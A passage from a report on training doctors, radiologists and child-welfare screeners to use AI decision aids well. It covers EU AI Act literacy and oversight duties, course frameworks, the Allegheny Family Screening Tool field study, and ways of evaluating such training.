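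To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hold rate from 65% to 75%, researchers would need about 325 relevant cases each from trained and untrained doctors, or about 1,300 answers from each group. With six cases per doctor, as in Pakistan, each group would need about 217 doctors. With 20 cases, as in Japan, it would need 65, provided that every doctor sees both sound and flawed advice. The true number would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. A trial of this size is feasible, since Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists for their experiment.

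## Training at work, legal duties and what has been measured

Outside research trials, employers and professional societies teach professionals about AI decision aids, sometimes because the law requires it. Hardly anyone has measured whether this training changes how professionals use the AI's advice.

### What EU law requires

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the European Union as the only jurisdiction that requires organisations across the whole economy to teach their staff about AI. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has imposed this duty since February 2025 on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Both originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

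The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know and how they will use the AI. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

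Article 4 does not mention uncertainty displays or explanations, so a hospital can largely decide what to teach. Even under the stricter wording, employers did not have to measure what employees know, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The Act has more specific rules for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring and many AI medical devices. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Attending a course is presumably not enough, since overseers also need competence, but the article does not specify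 how to test competence.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | All providers and deployers | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
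| Assign competent, trained overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |

The 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties to these dates, and some systems will be exempt for longer. If a bank's credit-scoring software was in use before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

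The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices where the law on those devices already gives equal protection. It has no such power over Article 26, so hospitals would still need trained overseers.

Article 14 comes close to describing the skill that training should teach, because interpreting the output correctly should help people tell good advice from bad. But it warns only of overreliance and does not mention the opposite error, underreliance. A regulator who checked only for awareness of automation bias would have approved the course in the hundred-case example, even though it lowered accuracy.

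*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for putting the duty to raise awareness mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on design and context. A software company that puts a warning in the manual, for example, cannot control how many scans a hospital expects a radiologist to read in an hour. The paper also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector who reads the warning still can't easily find out whether a radiologist remembered it at the end of a long shift.

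### What courses offer

*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (2025), a joint syllabus from four American societies in radiology, medical physics and imaging informatics, recommends competencies for four groups: clinicians who use AI, people who buy it, clinicians who work with developers, and the developers themselves. This division makes sense because a buyer should ask where the developers calibrated a score, while a radiologist needs to know what the score means for the patient.

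SIIM, the imaging informatics society that led the work, describes the syllabus as a flexible framework. Hospitals can adapt it to their own software, but two radiologists trained under it may have very different amounts of practice with heatmaps and scores.

A United Kingdom programme for workers in general aims to train 10 million people by 2030. Velasco and colleagues describe a government benchmark that sets out technical, non-technical and ethical skills for using AI at work. An official website offers short, free courses from industry that are assessed against this benchmark, and workers who complete them earn a digital badge. The badge shows that a worker finished an approved course, which is much weaker evidence that they can spot an AI's errors than a test of that skill would be.

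Velasco and colleagues propose that employers match the training to how people use AI:

| Level | Who it covers | What they should understand | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone in the organisation | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as made-up output | Awareness training |
| Operational | People who use AI in their job | How their system fails, and how to interpret and check its output | Training on that system, and why it suits the role |
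| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to notice malfunctions and bias, and when to override | An assessment of competence, reviewed every year or when the system changes |

A radiologist using a high-risk mammography tool would belong to the oversight level, the only level at which the employer has to assess ability. But there is no validated way to assess it. Velasco and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lintner (2024), which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few beyond basic validity. Velasco and colleagues therefore advise against certificates for now, because they would make untested courses look rigorous.

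Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what the older, stricter wording of Article 4 requires. They give three likely reasons: companies mostly teach people to be productive with AI, courses don't have to be accredited, and there is no good way to measure the results. The focus on productivity could easily affect doctors, who could learn to write excellent prompts and still accept a wrong answer because it comes with a citation, as many physicians seem to have done in the study of citations.

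### A risk score that workers had to work out for themselves

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score for years with very little training. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who does not want an investigation has to go through an override process.

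Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Several workers remembered basic training, years earlier, in how to run the tool and view the score. Few remembered being told which information it used or how much each item counted. The screen showed only the score or a message that the case required a particular decision.

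The county had published documents about the model online, but it deliberately told its workers little. The tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood the model would change the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers therefore taught themselves. They guessed what the score would be before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran it with and without a particular relative to see how much the score changed. They got a lot right this way, but not everything:

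| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | It did raise the score for past reports |
| Younger children get higher scores | This was largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| A family's welfare records raise the score | It had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
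| The type of allegation matters little (some workers) | It had used broad types of allegation since 2018 |

The last two beliefs may have been correct before the county changed the model in 2018, or they may always have been wrong. Either way, years of daily use had not corrected them.

A more basic limitation of the guessing was that workers got immediate feedback on whether they had predicted the score, but none on whether the score was right. A screener who correctly guesses 19 still doesn't know whether the child is in danger. The rule cards for handwritten digits had the same limitation.

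The workers had good reasons to doubt some scores, because they had information the model lacked. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In an earlier analysis of the county's records, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers could reliably detect and override erroneous scores. Professionals can therefore learn to use a score selectively without much formal training, at least when they have separate information. The field study did not measure how often the workers' overrides were right, so it cannot show how much better they would have done with training.

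Some of the workers' reliance on the score came from pressure at work rather than from how they interpreted it. An analytics team met every month to discuss how often workers overrode the tool on high-risk cases, and some workers followed it against their own judgement to avoid attention. Workers also had to write an explanation when they overrode a high score. Those who reported possible errors said the replies tended to explain why the score was right. A course on reading the score would not have removed this pressure, which is a good reason for Article 26 to require authority and support for overseers as well as training.

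Child-welfare screeners in *Sibyl* (2021) also struggled to interpret a model's score. Each team used the model in simulated reviews of seven to nine cases. The screeners tended to disregard the prediction when it conflicted with their intuition, and said they did not know "enough of what the score means" to use it accurately.

### Designing training with the workers

After the Allegheny study, some of the researchers began to plan training. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) propose that researchers and workers first agree on what a trained person should be able to do, such as recognising cases where the model is less reliable, then decide how to measure that ability, and only then design the exercises. Course designers often start with the material instead, and may produce a lecture that explains SHAP values well but doesn't help anyone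 make decisions.

The researchers sketched two exercises. In one, workers decide old cases with the model's prediction and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the model's score and see how close they were, much as they had been doing informally. The first seems more useful because workers could learn when to disagree with the score. It might also reduce the county's worry about manipulation, since workers could learn which kinds of cases the model gets wrong without seeing how it weighs each input.

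It is hard to decide what counts as a right answer in the first exercise, because the model predicts removal from home and the workers mainly wanted to know whether the child was currently safe. Existing performance measures also used removal as the outcome. Grading workers on removal would teach them to imitate the model, so the researchers wanted workers to help design the measures.

The researchers did not plan to fully develop or introduce this training for the Allegheny tool, partly because they expected workers to need a different kind of tool. Their later randomised experiment tested quick practice on child-welfare cases, but with novices.

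### How to evaluate a course at work

Employers can evaluate a course by asking whether staff liked it, testing what they know, measuring what they do with the AI, or checking whether patients or clients are better off. The first two are easiest. Asking staff about their behaviour is nearly as easy, but their answers can be misleading. In the Allegheny study, one screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score.

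Computer records are more reliable than memory. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital could combine these logs with its medical records to see how often radiologists followed the software's advice before and after a training course.

This would still not show whether the course had worked, because radiologists who accept fewer flags may have learned to spot the wrong ones or may just have become more sceptical. The hospital has to find out which flags were right and, ideally, what the radiologists thought before seeing them.

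*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which measured the results of using AI in real breast screening. Radiologists using AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard screening, and had almost half as many scans to read. The trial compared screening with and without AI, so it does not show what training contributed.

Measuring the effect of training on missed cancers would require many more radiologists than most hospitals employ. The AI-supported group in MASAI found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 30 cancers. If the AI misses one in ten, about three of those will be cancers it missed. The trial design proposed for doctors needed about 325 cases per group in which the AI was wrong and the doctor was right at first. Collecting that many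 in ordinary work would take more than 100 radiologists per group a year, even if they spotted every cancer the AI missed before seeing its output.

A test on old cases with known outcomes is much more practical. A radiologist could read 40 of them in a session, including ten that the software got wrong, and record an answer before and after seeing its output. The hospital could then calculate the switch rate and the hold rate for its staff as a group, though ten errors are too few to judge an individual. People may also be more careful in a test than at work, so good results would show that they can use the output well, but not that they usually do.

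### What stands in the way

Missed cancers are rare, which also makes it hard to learn about them on the job. When software wrongly flags a healthy breast, further tests often reveal the mistake within weeks, but a cancer missed by both the software and the radiologist may not come to light for months or years, perhaps at another hospital. Radiologists will therefore learn more from experience about false alarms than about missed cancers. A course could make up for this by including many missed cancers.

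In child welfare, the lack of feedback is worse, because nobody visits the family if the agency decides against an investigation. Kawakami and colleagues recommend giving workers regular feedback on their decisions and what happened afterwards, but the agency would first have to find out what happened in the cases nobody investigated.

Training also takes time away from patients and clients. A 20-hour course like the one for doctors in Pakistan would take a department of 40 doctors 800 working hours. Professionals then need time to use what they have learned. The two supervisors researchers observed in Allegheny made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or one every six or seven minutes. One screener said people usually follow the score more when they are in a hurry.

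Changing workflows can make careful use of AI depend less on individual effort. In MASAI, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's marks, then looked at any marks. This order gives them a chance to notice a cancer the software has missed, without having to remember a lesson about automation bias. Conti recommends combining targeted training with standard procedures for interpreting scans, but the article is an opinion piece and tested neither.

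People also forget what they have learned. The Allegheny workers had been trained years earlier, and most remembered little about the model, although they may never have learned much about it. The yearly review that Velasco and colleagues propose would catch some of this forgetting, but skills that people rarely use may fade in less than a year. For example, a radiologist who sees three missed cancers a year gets little practice in catching them.

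Software updates can make even a well-remembered lesson wrong, as in the night-time highways example. After an update, employers could run the new version on the old test cases and tell staff which rules from the course no longer hold. This would be cheaper than repeating the whole course, which is often unnecessary.
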